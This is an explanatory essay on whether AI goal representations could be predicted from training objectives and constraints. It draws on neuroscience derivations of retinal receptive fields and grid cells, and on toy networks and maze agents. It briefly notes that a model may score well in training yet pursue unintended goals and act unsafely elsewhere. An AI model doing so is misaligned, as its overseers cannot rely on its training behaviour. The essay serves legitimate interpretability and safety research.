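# Predicting how AI systems represent goals from their training objective and constraints

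## The question, and the argument that would answer it

Most present-day AI systems are neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts these strengths, called weights, step by step until the network's outputs score well. A goal representation is the internal activity, or the set of weights, that encodes what the system is pursuing and steers its actions accordingly. If one forms, it does so during training, without a programmer writing it in, so researchers have to search the trained network to find it. Predicting it would mean working out before training what form it will take, given the training objective (the quantity that training pushes the system to improve), the training data and the constraints the system is trained under.

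This kind of argument has a precedent in neuroscience, where theorists have derived the activity of some brain cells by asking what would best serve a stated purpose with limited resources. They have done this for the receptive fields of visual neurons (the patterns of light that make a cell respond) and, more controversially, for grid cells, which fire at evenly spaced places as an animal moves. Whether the same reasoning can predict how goals are represented is an open question.

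### What a prediction would be good for

*Introducing Project Telos*, which presents a project to detect the goals of AI systems, reports that the field has no robust method for doing so. Good behaviour in training does not establish what a model's goals are. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that a model can do well on the quantity it was trained on and still act unsafely in a different setting.

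Inspectors who had a prediction would know what to look for. The AI company DeepMind had this advantage in 2018, when it trained a network to keep track of its own position in a virtual environment and units with grid-like activity appeared. Neuroscientists had by then studied grid cells for more than a decade, and DeepMind's *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents* credits their work with "giving us clues about what to look for". Researchers have no comparable catalogue of goal representations. They have found some by inspection. For example, MATS, a research training programme, lists eleven channels that track the goal's location in a maze-solving network. But each search starts more or less from scratch.

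A prediction also lets an inspector notice when a system does something unexpected. Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* that asking what would be best is often useful for finding where the real system departs from it, because the departure can reveal an unexpected goal or constraint. Levine (2026) judges in *Math for AI safety* that a theory able to predict from an agent's training what it is in effect maximising "would be an important advance in AI safety".

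### A network with four points to sort

A very small network is enough to illustrate most of the vocabulary. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) discusses one that Jarvis and colleagues devised. The network has to sort four points into two classes. Each point has coordinates x and y, each either +1 or −1, and its class depends on whether x and y match. This task, known as XOR, is a classic test because no straight line in the plane separates the classes. In this version, each point also has a third coordinate, z, which reveals the class because it differs between the classes by a distance Δ. The network has one layer of hidden units between input and output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes on that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

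The objective is the quantity that training pushes the network to improve, here the accuracy of its sorting. A constraint is a limit on how the network can improve it. In this network, a unit's activity cannot be negative, and training penalizes large weights and strong activity. A representation is a pattern of internal activity that carries information about something and that later processing uses. Two quite different representations solve the task. The hidden layer can ignore x and y and read the class from z, using two units, one for each class, or it can ignore z and give each of the four points its own unit.

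The network learns the two-unit solution when Δ is large and the four-unit solution when Δ is small. Whittington and Dorrell trace the switch to the penalty the network minimizes, and a simplified calculation shows how that can work. Suppose the penalty is the sum of squared weights. To turn a signal of size Δ into an output of size 1, a unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v needs vwΔ = 1. The penalty is smallest when both weights are 1/√Δ, which gives 2/Δ, and this grows without limit as Δ shrinks. The penalty for a network that works from x and y alone doesn't depend on Δ, so below some value of Δ the four-unit solution has the smaller penalty. Someone who knew the task, the penalty and Δ could have predicted the hidden layer's code without looking at it.

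To check such a statement, researchers use two tools. The first is a probe, a simple model, usually linear, that they train to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. A probe for x should succeed on the four-unit network, where two of the units are active only when x is +1, and fail on the two-unit network, where the hidden activity no longer depends on x. Success shows that the information is present in a readable form, but not that the network uses it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. The rat's brain may carry the texture of the walls in an easily readable format, even though texture makes no difference to the task. Researchers therefore need the second tool, an intervention, in which they change the internal activity and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. *What Does it Mean for a Neural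 Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) treats this as an important check on any probe. Silencing one unit should spoil the four-unit network's answer for a single point and the two-unit network's answers for a whole class.

### An agent with a maze to solve

Sorting points involves no goal in any interesting sense, because a system has to act to have one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which each action receives a numerical score, the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Their agents see a picture of an eight-by-eight maze and move one square at a time. Reaching a particular object, such as a red cross, gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives −0.1. An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it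 observes or remembers.

The value function gives the total future reward expected from each state under a given policy. For an agent that walks straight to the object, a square three steps away is worth −0.1 − 0.1 + 1 = 0.8. Later reward is usually discounted, meaning that each further step into the future multiplies it by a factor γ between 0 and 1. If V(n) is the value of a square n steps away, then V(1) = 1 and V(n) = −0.1 + γV(n−1). With γ = 0.9, squares one, two and three steps away are worth 1, 0.8 and 0.62. The values rise towards the object, so an agent that represented them internally could reach it by always stepping to the neighbouring square with the highest value.

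An agent that reaches an object in a maze could have a network that encodes the object's location, or one that maps pictures to moves with no separate record of any target. The reward also doesn't determine what the target is. If every training maze contains a red cross and nothing else worth reaching, "go to red things" and "go to crosses" earn the same reward. A forecast of the goal representation would have to say both what the agent pursues and how its network encodes it.

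### What, how and why

Levenstein and colleagues sort models by the problem they solve. A descriptive model describes the activity, a mechanistic model explains how it arises from parts and processes, and a normative model explains why it would be best by deriving it from an objective and constraints. The four-point network has been given all three kinds of account. The statement that each point has its own unit is descriptive. Jarvis and colleagues gave a mechanistic account of the switch between solutions, in which the two grow at different speeds during training and the network ends up with the faster one. Whittington and Dorrell's account in terms of cost is normative.

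In this network, the solution learned fastest is also the best one under the objective and constraints. Other networks may quickly learn a solution that is not the best, and a normative theory will then predict the wrong one unless training lasts long enough, and leaves the network free enough, to replace it. Besides an objective and constraints, a normative model needs the assumption that the system has actually been optimised. This assumption is the approach's weak point, and Levenstein and colleagues note that evolution does not guarantee it. In the mammalian eye, for example, the light-sensitive cells lie at the back of the retina, behind the nerve fibres, which leave through a hole and so create a blind spot that the octopus eye lacks.

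When a system falls short of the predicted optimum, a theorist can either drop the assumption of optimality or revise the objective. Foraging rodents, for example, stay too long at feeding sites and accept long waits that a pure maximiser of food would refuse. Redish and colleagues could make this behaviour optimal again by adding a hidden penalty to the objective. But with enough freedom to add penalties, a theorist can make almost any behaviour optimal. Later behavioural and neurophysiological work gave this particular penalty some support by linking it to the animals' response to leaving an option behind.

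### Predicting and fitting

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether a theory gains more support from facts it predicted than from facts it was built to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another predicts all hundred results before the first toss, and the first 99 predictions are correct. Both now hold the same theory and have the same evidence for it, yet it seems far more sensible to trust the second person about the hundredth toss, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method and reciting known results does not.

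John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes denied that a hypothesis gains extra support from predicting evidence before it is seen. Keynes argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some independent reason for it, and that the support comes from that reason rather than the timing. Fitting a hypothesis to known data is also clearly legitimate in some cases. In Colin Howson's example, someone draws many tickets from an urn of black and white tickets and uses them to estimate the proportion that are black. The estimate fits the draws by construction, but the draws still support it very well because the proportion was the only unknown.

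A normative theorist can adjust the objective, the constraints, their relative weight and the details of the network until the theory produces the known answer. Much of the dispute over grid cells is about adjustments of this kind. A fair standard is what philosophers call use-novelty, under which a fact counts in a theory's favour if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, even if the fact was already known. For goal representations, the cleanest test is stricter and also easy to arrange. The theorist writes down the prediction before anyone inspects the network.

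### The four premises

To state the hope precisely, let θ be all the weights of a network, and let J(θ) be the quantity that training reduces, which is the network's error on the data plus any penalty for the resources it uses. Let J* be the lowest value of J that the architecture allows. A network is near-optimal if J(θ) is at most J* + ε, for some small margin ε. The argument is as follows.

1. The objective, the data and the constraints can be written down, so that J is known. An influence on the outcome that nobody had listed, or could state in usable form, would count against this.
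2. Training brings the system to within ε of J*. A trained system that stays well short of the optimum, in a way that alters its representation, would count against this.
3. Near-optimal systems share one representation, up to differences that do not matter for the question. Two networks that score equally well but encode relevant quantities in ways that no harmless relabelling could reconcile would count against this.
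4. That representation carries the goal as a variable of its own. A near-optimal agent in which no separable part of the activity or weights sets what it pursues would count against this.

If all four hold, a theorist can derive the goal representation by finding one near-optimal solution on paper and locating the goal variable in it, because the trained system will have the same variable in the same form. "Harmless" differences include the order in which the units are numbered and, for many purposes, a rotation of the whole pattern of activity, but not the difference between pursuing red things and pursuing crosses.

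Training must come close to the optimum, and near-optimal systems must agree, but making one requirement easier to meet makes the other harder. A larger margin ε is easier for training to reach, but it admits more networks and so more ways of encoding the same task. Constraints reduce this conflict by distinguishing between networks that perform equally well. In the four-point task, both hidden layers sort perfectly, so they differ not in accuracy but in the penalty on large weights. Whittington and Dorrell report a similar result for linear networks, whose units only add and scale their inputs. Many arrangements of weights compute the same function, but when training penalises large weights, the function determines the arrangement. It is much less certain how far this extends to large nonlinear networks. Levine observes that even for small networks trained on the multiplication table of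 a mathematical group, where theory gives a full list of the possible building blocks, researchers still find out which ones a network uses only after training it.

Researchers can attempt prediction without relying on optimality or uniqueness. Brown and Young use their maze agents' training history to forecast which objects the agents will choose. *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, a 2026 research agenda that builds on that work, proposes to extend the method to language models, where nobody has yet shown that it works. The agenda assumes that behaviour in unfamiliar situations has structure, that a few interpretable variables capture it, that information about training predicts those variables, and that a mapping learned from similar systems carries over to new ones. It describes these variables as "a layer below behaviour and above internals", so a successful prediction would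 identify what a system pursues but not how the network encodes it.

### What a theory of deep learning could supply

The four premises require a good deal of theory about how networks learn, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging. They call it learning mechanics and expect it to resemble physics in being mathematical, concerned with averages over many units, and testable by measurement. They make a strong case that the objective, data and constraints can be written down. Architecture, data, task and learning rule are all explicit in deep learning, and an experimenter can record every weight and activation, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. But they concede that natural data have so far been too complex to describe simply, so a theorist can have every training example and still not know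 which regularities in them shape the network.

One of their examples is a representation that theorists did derive from an objective and a constraint. In 2020, Papyan and colleagues studied networks that sort inputs into C classes. They found that by the end of training, the activity in the last hidden layer clusters tightly around one average per class. The C averages are equally far apart, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron when there are four. Theorists later showed that this arrangement minimises the training loss when training also includes a small penalty on the network's weights. The derivation has little room for adjustment, which is a strength, but it came after the observation.

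Simon and colleagues think learning mechanics could contribute two things to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks into features and algorithms that people can understand. The first is a firm basis for the field's working assumptions, which are that features correspond to directions in activation space, that they sit in identifiable parts of the network, that only a few are active at a time, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. A mathematical theory could show when these assumptions hold, when they fail, and whether they follow from the data and the training process. This matters for predicting how goals are represented, because a probe designed to find a direction will miss a goal stored in some other form. The second contribution would be an account of how mechanisms form during training. Simon and colleagues compare its role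 to that of evolution in biology, which helps explain an organism's structure through the process that produced it.

They collect much encouraging evidence that near-optimal systems share a representation. Networks with different starting weights, architectures and even kinds of data often develop similar internal activity, and the similarity tends to grow with size and performance. But the apparent convergence depends heavily on how similarity is measured, and they list finding the proper measure among the problems they hope to see solved within a decade. Even with a proper measure, general similarity would be too weak for the argument about goals, because two agents could represent walls, corridors and objects almost identically and differ only in the small part of the activity that selects a target.

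They also acknowledge that their theory is far from explaining goals. They divide the study of deep learning into levels like physics, biology and psychology, and put a model's goals, personality and capabilities under psychology. Learning mechanics is the physics, the level farthest from psychology, and interpretability lies between them. The theory they foresee would therefore mainly help answer whether the training problem can be specified, how close training comes to the optimum, and how much the resulting representations agree. Work at the other two levels would still be needed to determine whether any part of such a representation is a goal.

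## Receptive fields derived from efficient coding

A visual neuron's receptive field, the pattern of light that makes it respond, covers only a small part of the scene. Theorists write it as a set of weights, one for each point of the image, positive where light excites the cell and negative where light inhibits it. Ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, typically have receptive fields with an opposing centre and surround. An ON cell fires when the centre is brighter than the surround, and an OFF cell fires when the centre is darker. Their signals pass through a relay, the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), to the primary visual cortex (V1), where a typical cell responds to an edge or bar at a particular angle.

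In 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that sensory neurons do this processing to remove redundancy from their input, which lets the brain carry the same information with less activity. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, puts the idea in terms of information theory. A code has a capacity C, the most information its symbols could carry, and an entropy H, the information they carry on average. Its redundancy is 1 − H/C. Written English is redundant because E appears about once in ten letters and Z about once in a thousand, and because the letter H is likely to follow a T. Images are redundant because neighbouring points usually have similar brightness. If each ganglion cell signalled only the brightness of its own point, its signal would mostly duplicate those of its neighbours.

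### Whitening, and how noise limits it

In *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, Atick and Redlich (1992) argue that the retina's goal is to make its outputs as statistically independent as possible. In practice this means whitening, which removes correlations and gives every component of the signal the same variance.

A two-pixel example shows how this works. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The sum channel, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and the difference channel, (x₁ − x₂)/√2, are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Dividing each channel by its standard deviation brings both variances to 1, which means a gain of about 0.73 for the sum and 3.16 for the difference. Converting back to pixels gives one output cell that computes 1.94x₁ − 1.22x₂ and another that computes 1.94x₂ − 1.22x₁. Each cell responds to its own pixel and subtracts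 its neighbour, which is a two-pixel version of a centre-surround receptive field.

Adding independent noise of variance 0.1 to each pixel adds the same amount of noise to each channel. This noise is small compared with the signal in the sum, but as large as the signal in the difference, where a gain of 3.16 would amplify both. A simple remedy is to multiply each channel first by the fraction of its variance that is signal, which is 1.9/2.0 = 0.95 for the sum and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for the difference. The gains then fall to 0.69 and 1.58. With noise of variance 0.5, they are 0.57 and 0.53, and the weight on the neighbouring pixel goes from negative to very slightly positive, so the surround disappears. The best code therefore keeps some redundancy when its input is noisy because, as Atick points out, redundancy makes it possible to tell signal from noise.

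In a whole image, spatial frequencies take the place of the sum and the difference. Low frequencies are broad gradients of light, and high frequencies are fine detail. In natural scenes the power at spatial frequency k falls roughly as 1/k², so the amplitude falls roughly as 1/k and a whitening filter needs a gain that rises in proportion to k. At high frequencies the signal falls below the noise, so the gain has to decrease. A filter that favours the frequencies in between has a receptive field with a centre and an opposing surround.

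Atick and Redlich assumed that noise comes mainly from the random arrival of photons, so its relative strength depends on the scene's brightness. From this and the assumption of whitening, they derived how contrast sensitivity should change with the average light level. At low spatial frequencies, the smallest detectable change in brightness should grow roughly in proportion to the background brightness (Weber's law), and at high frequencies with its square root (the De Vries–Rose law). They compared the resulting curves with measurements of visual perception.

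But whitening doesn't determine what any single cell looks like. In the two-pixel example, the rescaled sum and difference channels are just as white as the two centre-surround cells, and so is any other rotation of them. The calculation produced centre-surround cells because it also assumed that each output should stay as close as possible to its own pixel. The gap also appears in simulations. Jun, Field and Pearson (2021), in *Scene statistics and noise determine the relative arrangement of receptive field mosaics*, trained a model retina to transmit as much information as possible about natural images. Centre-surround filters emerged, but not when they used artificial images with the same pairwise correlations and none of the higher-order structure. Atick had held that pairwise correlations were enough to account for retinal receptive fields, and they probably are if the theorist also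 assumes that each cell stays local.

### Sparse coding and oriented filters

Bruno Olshausen and David Field derived oriented receptive fields in 1996 from a different objective. They described a patch of an image, I(x), as a weighted sum of features φᵢ(x), where the weight aᵢ is the activity of unit i. They then looked for the features and activities that minimise

E = Σₓ [I(x) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ).

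The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the real patch and the patch rebuilt from the features, summed over all pixels x. The second term penalizes activity. S can be, for example, the absolute value of aᵢ, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and low activity. The algorithm finds the best activities for each patch with the features held fixed, then changes the features slightly to lower the average E, and repeats. It also has to hold the size of the features steady, because otherwise it could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by enlarging the features and shrinking the activities.

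The features learned from patches of natural photographs were small, oriented and tuned to a particular scale, much like the receptive fields of cells in V1. *The Computational Lens* (2023) compares the sparseness condition to describing a scene in a few simple words.

A line of four pixels, each with value 1, shows why the penalty favours oriented features. A code with one feature per pixel needs four units with activity 1. A code with a line-shaped feature, whose four weights are each 1/2, needs one unit with activity 2. Both codes rebuild the line exactly, and the squared weights of every feature add up to 1, so all the features are the same size. The absolute activities add up to 4 in the first code and 2 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the line-shaped feature. The squared activities add up to 4 in both, so a penalty on squares would be the same for both. Whittington and Dorrell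 make the general point that penalties on squares leave a code free to rotate, while other common penalties, and the rule that firing rates cannot be negative, remove that freedom and so constrain individual neurons. Similar limits matter when a small network has to represent many features with few units.

### A narrow retina in a trained network

Theories that use whitening for the retina and sparseness for the cortex don't explain why two stages of one visual system should have different objectives. One earlier proposal was that the retina limits its connections and V1 limits its firing. Another study found that efficient coding with a penalty on firing produces centre-surround filters when there is noise and edge detectors when there is none. Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, objected that neither account explains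 why the retina and the cortex should differ in the way it requires. They looked for one objective and one constraint that would produce both kinds of filter.

The experimenters trained networks to sort small greyscale photographs into ten categories, such as trucks and frogs. The first two layers represented the retina, and the later ones represented the visual areas of the brain. Each layer consisted of channels, and each channel applied one filter across the whole image. They varied the number of channels in the second layer, the retina's output, to imitate the limited number of fibres in the optic nerve. After training, they measured each channel's receptive field by calculating how its activity would change in response to small changes in a blank image. They trained ten networks for each condition.

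When the retina's output layer had 32 channels, as many as the other filtering layers, it learned mostly oriented filters. With four, two or one, it learned centre-surround filters, and oriented filters appeared in the next layer, where the network widened again. The task, images and training method stayed the same, so the narrowing caused the change. A second narrow layer, representing the LGN, also developed centre-surround filters. In a further test, the experimenters let every unit at the retina's output learn its own filter, which limited the number of units but not the number of cell types. Centre-surround filters emerged again, and the units fell into ON and OFF groups. The only exception was when no filtering layers followed the retina, and the filter shapes then varied from one run to the next. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) extended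 the experiment to colour and found units that oppose one colour to another as well as centre to surround.

These networks had to recognise objects, whereas Atick and Redlich's model retina had to pass on information, yet both objectives lead to centre-surround filters. The filters alone therefore can't show which objective produced them. A constraint that works in one model also may not work in another. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the narrow layer with noise and an activity penalty, the filters stayed oriented at every setting that still allowed the network to do its task. They caution that their set-up differs in many ways from the one in which noise had worked.

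The retina's output also depended on the number of layers after it. With fewer layers, the output was less linear and kept less of the image, but it separated the categories better. Slapik (2025), in *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, found a similar pattern in a different family of networks, where first-layer features responded more selectively to particular images and categories in two-layer networks than in deeper ones. This fits a difference between species. Frogs have retinal cells that detect small, dark, jerkily moving objects such as flies, while the most common ganglion cells in primates respond to simple spots of light. Biologists already knew of this difference, however, and Lindsey and colleagues admit that primates also have strongly nonlinear retinal cells.

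### Which results were predictions

Most of the famous derivations came after the facts they explain. Stephen Kuffler described centre-surround cells in 1953, and David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described oriented cells in the visual cortex in 1959, nearly four decades before Olshausen and Field derived the oriented cells' receptive fields. The derivations use few adjustable parts, but the theorists knew the answer when they chose their objectives.

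Theorists extended whitening from space to time and predicted that the LGN should even out the slow fluctuations that dominate natural scenes. Dan, Atick and Reid later tested this prediction in *Efficient Coding of Natural Scenes in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus* (1996). They showed films, including *Casablanca*, to anaesthetised cats and recorded from single LGN neurons. Between 3 and 15 cycles per second, the power of the responses was almost flat, varying by about 10 percent on average. As a control, they showed white noise, which has no correlations to remove. The power of the responses to noise rose with frequency, as it should if the cells boost fast changes by an amount suited to natural input. The test covered only X-cells, the type the theory was about, and response power was not flat outside the 3–15 range. Dan and colleagues attribute this to noise and to the time a neuron takes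 to respond.

Later experiments on the primate retina give whitening less support. Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, compared the receptive fields of 172 marmoset ganglion cells under white noise and under natural films. In all four groups of cells, the surround was stronger under the films, as the theory predicts. But when the team calculated how much these filters flattened the films' spatial spectrum, they found a significant effect only in the ON parasol cells. *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* (2024) also runs against the theory. It reports redundant coding in marmoset retinas when natural photographs were moved across them along the paths of real eye movements. Whitening describes part of what the retina does, but the theory did not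 predict which cells it would fit.

The best-known candidate for an advance prediction concerns how ganglion cells are arranged. The receptive fields of each type of ganglion cell tile the retina in a pattern called a mosaic. An ON mosaic and an OFF mosaic that carry the same kind of visual information could be aligned, with ON and OFF centres close together; anti-aligned, with each centre falling in the gaps of the other mosaic; or positioned independently. Earlier anatomical studies mostly pointed to independence.

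In 2021, Roy, Jun and colleagues, in *Inter-mosaic coordination of retinal receptive fields*, used an efficient coding model to predict how ON and OFF mosaics are aligned. The model had 100 cells, noise at the input and the output, and a fixed average firing rate, and it maximised the information that the cells' firing carries about natural images. The cells formed one ON mosaic and one OFF mosaic, which were anti-aligned. The team then mapped receptive fields in rat retinas with an array of 512 electrodes and analysed similar recordings from macaques. They reduced each receptive field to a point and calculated how crowded the ON and OFF points were as they slid one mosaic across the other. If the mosaics are anti-aligned in their natural position, sliding one brings the ON and OFF points closer together.

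The mosaics were anti-aligned in two matched pairs of cell types in rats and one in macaques. The three pairs averaged 0.39, 0.33 and 0.68 on an index where positive values mean anti-alignment. For comparison, the team combined ON and OFF mosaics from different retinas, which cannot be coordinated, and these averaged close to zero. Mosaics of cells that carry different kinds of information looked independent. The samples were small, with three to five retinas for each matched pair.

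This may not have been a prediction made in advance. The paper presents the theory before the measurements, but the abstract of the grant that funded the work already reports anti-alignment in rats as preliminary data. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists the abstract without a date. The abstract also reports that OFF mosaics carrying different information were anti-aligned and that the corresponding ON mosaics were aligned, but neither finding appears in the published results. The abstract mentions no monkey data, so the macaque comparison may have been a new test.

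The other reason is that the theory could have accommodated the opposite outcome. Jun and colleagues found that the best arrangement depends on the amount of noise in the cells' output. When noise is low, cells do best with low firing thresholds, so neighbouring ON and OFF cells will often fire for the same image. Placing the two cells on exactly the same spot reduces this waste, because light there can hardly excite both at once. When noise is high, cells do best to fire only for strong signals. Neighbouring ON and OFF cells then rarely fire together, so the mosaics can spread out and sample more places. Images with more extreme brightness or contrast also favour spreading out. The noise levels that Jun and colleagues tried, all of which they consider physiologically plausible, produced both arrangements. They therefore reasoned backwards from the real mosaics and concluded that the retina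 is suited to dim or low-contrast scenes. The model predicted some form of coordination, contrary to most of the earlier anatomy, but it could not be used to determine which form without an independent measurement of noise.

The benefit of anti-alignment was also small. In the model, aligned mosaics carried only about 4 percent less information than anti-aligned ones, while removing the surrounds reduced the information by about 19 percent. If the margin ε is 5 percent of the optimum, a retina within it could have had either arrangement. Real mosaics are anti-aligned, which suggests either that evolution came very close to the optimum or that the arrangement has some other use. Roy and colleagues mention that it may help V1 build oriented receptive fields.

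Another prediction of efficient coding depends less on such small margins. Scenes differ systematically from the ground to the sky, and in *Panoramic visual statistics shape retina-wide organization of receptive fields*, Gupta, Młynarski and colleagues (2023) used this difference to predict that receptive fields should change from the top of the retina to the bottom. They do in mice, and the surround is markedly asymmetric in cells with receptive fields near the horizon.

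### Why the method worked for vision

Early vision suited this kind of theory unusually well. Its input can be measured, since anyone with a camera can collect natural scenes and calculate their correlations, and Atick called such knowledge essential to the whole programme. The constraints were few and physical (noise, the energy used in firing and the number of fibres), though theorists still needed numbers for them, as the mosaics show. The objective was how much a cell's activity reveals about an image. This depends only on the image and the activity, so a theorist can calculate it without knowing what the animal wants.

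These advantages shrink deeper in the brain. Atick expected that explaining the cortex would require more complex regularities than the pairwise correlations he used for the retina. Whittington and Dorrell observe that for much of vision, researchers often don't know the task. Even in Lindsey and colleagues' networks, which were trained to recognise objects, the best retina depended on how much processing came after it. Theorists have also applied efficient coding to reward, where the relevant statistics describe what an animal stands to gain and can't be recorded with a camera.

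## Grid cells, and the dispute over what produces them

Grid cells test the normative method much further from the senses, in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain region that feeds into the hippocampus. Each place cell in the hippocampus fires when the animal is in one spot, or in a few scattered ones. A grid cell fires at many spots, which form a regular lattice across the floor. Each spot has six equally distant neighbours, so researchers call the lattice hexagonal.

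Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, review the attempts to explain these cells and set out four properties that a theory should account for:

- **Hexagonal lattices.** Each cell fires at the points of a hexagonal lattice.
- **Modules.** Grid cells come in groups. The cells of one module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, shifted relative to one another so that together they cover the floor.
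- **Several modules.** Each animal has a handful of modules, and the spacing differs from one to the next.
- **Conjunctive cells.** Some cells fire at lattice points only when the animal is heading in a particular direction.

### Path integration

Path integration means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Someone who walks three metres east and four metres north in the dark can work out that the starting point is five metres away. In a neural code, a pattern of activity g(x) stands for position x, and after a step Δx the network has to turn g(x) into g(x + Δx).

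Grid modules suit this task, as a track with 12 positions shows. Twelve place cells, one per position, are easy to update because each step passes the activity to the next cell, but a longer track needs more cells. Two grid modules could cover the same track, one with three cells that repeats every three positions and another with four cells that repeats every four. These seven cells distinguish all 12 positions because no two positions activate the same pair. A third module with five cells would extend the range to 60 positions. Each step still shifts the activity in every module by one cell, wherever the animal is. Cells that fired at random sets of places could also give each position its own combination, but the network would have to learn a separate update for every combination.

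Good experimental evidence links grid cells to path integration. Dorrell and Whittington cite a study in which removing one type of receptor from the region around the entorhinal cortex of mice disrupted grid cells, left other spatial cells intact and impaired path integration. This evidence doesn't explain why the brain uses hexagonal lattices for path integration.

Theorists came close to predicting grid cells before anyone had seen one. Samsonovich and McNaughton proposed a path-integrating circuit that encoded space periodically, which implied cells that fire on a lattice. Their lattice was square, whereas real grid cells fire on a hexagonal one. They derived it from a mechanism, a sheet of neurons on which a bump of activity moves as the animal does, rather than from an objective. Later models of this type, called continuous attractor networks, predicted that the relations between grid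 cells would stay the same across environments and behavioural states, and experiments confirmed this. But the modellers had wired these networks by hand to produce hexagonal patterns, so the models could not explain why hexagons would be best.

### Two trained networks from 2018

In 2018 two teams reported that grid-like activity emerges when a network learns to path integrate. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back on one another and so retain some information about earlier inputs. The networks received a simulated animal's velocity and had to output its x and y coordinates. Some hidden units developed lattice patterns of activity, but these were square in square arenas and hexagonal only in triangular ones. Real grid cells have hexagonal patterns even in square rooms.

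The other team, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind, used a more complex recurrent network that output its position as the activity of simulated place cells. The grid-like units were in a layer between the recurrent units and the output. Dropout switched off a random half of that layer's units at each training step.

The team then built the network into an agent that learned by reinforcement to find goals in virtual mazes. When the agent reached a goal, it stored the activity of the grid-like layer at that spot, and its policy later received the stored pattern together with the current one. The agent took shortcuts when new routes opened, and it navigated worse when the team silenced grid-like units. When the team replaced the stored pattern with the pattern for another place, the agent went to that place instead. This is strong evidence that the agent used the stored pattern as its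 target, although the team had built in this memory and chosen what it stored.

It is much less clear that the agent had grid cells. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) compared the most grid-like units of Banino's network with smoothed random noise and found that the units scored no higher for hexagonal symmetry. When the simulated animal walked past where a removed wall had stood, the units' activity usually froze, whereas real grid cells keep firing in an informative way. The agent's layer carried a usable code for position, but its hexagonal structure may not have contributed to that code.

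### From place cells to hexagons

Sorscher's group had already offered an explanation of why such different networks learn periodic patterns. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, pointed out that the networks share a smaller problem, which they call position encoding. The network's hidden units have to generate the activity of a set of simulated place cells through one layer of weights. Let P be a table of the desired place-cell activity, with a row for each location and a column for each cell. Let G be the corresponding table for the hidden units, and let W be the weights from hidden units to place cells. Training then minimises

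E = ‖P − GW‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the desired activity and the activity the network produces.

For any given G, ordinary regression supplies the best W, so only G remains to be found. Take a single hidden unit, write g for its activity across all locations, and fix the sum of its squared activity at 1. Minimising the error then amounts to maximising

gᵀΣg, where Σ = PPᵀ.

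Each entry of Σ measures how similar the desired place-cell activity is at two locations. If g improves by small steps, it changes according to

dg/dt = Σg − λg,

where λ keeps its overall size in check. Activity at one location therefore raises activity wherever the place-cell code is similar and lowers it wherever the code is opposed. Equations of this kind are known as pattern-forming systems, and mathematicians also use them to model the spots and stripes on animal coats. They closely resemble the equations of the hand-wired attractor networks, with Σ in place of the connections between neurons.

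The next step is to find which pattern grows fastest. If similarity depends only on the distance between two locations, the solutions are combinations of waves, and each wave's growth rate depends on its wavelength. When the place cells have broad, bell-shaped (Gaussian) fields, the longest waves grow fastest. The longest waves that fit in a square box run parallel to its walls, and crossing two of them produces a square grid, which explains Cueva and Wei's result.

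If place cells have an inhibitory surround, like centre-surround cells in the retina, waves of an intermediate length grow fastest. When the surround is twice as wide as the centre and the two balance exactly, that length is about 6.5 times the centre's width (measured as a standard deviation). These waves grow equally fast in every direction, so any mixture of them is equally good. Networks trained on such place cells learned irregular blobs.

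Requiring non-negative activity breaks the tie in favor of hexagonal grids. A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so the theory adds a penalty for values of g below zero. A square grid is the sum of two waves at right angles, and a hexagonal grid is the sum of three waves whose directions differ by 120 degrees. If both patterns have a variance of 1, the square one ranges from −2 to 2 and the hexagonal one from −1.22 to 2.45. The hexagonal pattern has shallower troughs, so it violates the constraint less.

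The formal proof expands the penalty in powers of g, and the cubic term is the first that differs between the tied patterns. The average of g³ is zero for the square pattern and about 0.82 for the hexagonal one. In general, this term favours sets of three waves whose direction arrows add up to zero, and three arrows of equal length do this only when they form an equilateral triangle. The proof holds when the penalty is weak. It also applies to many other constraints that treat positive and negative activity differently, so hexagons alone do not show that the constraint was non-negative firing.

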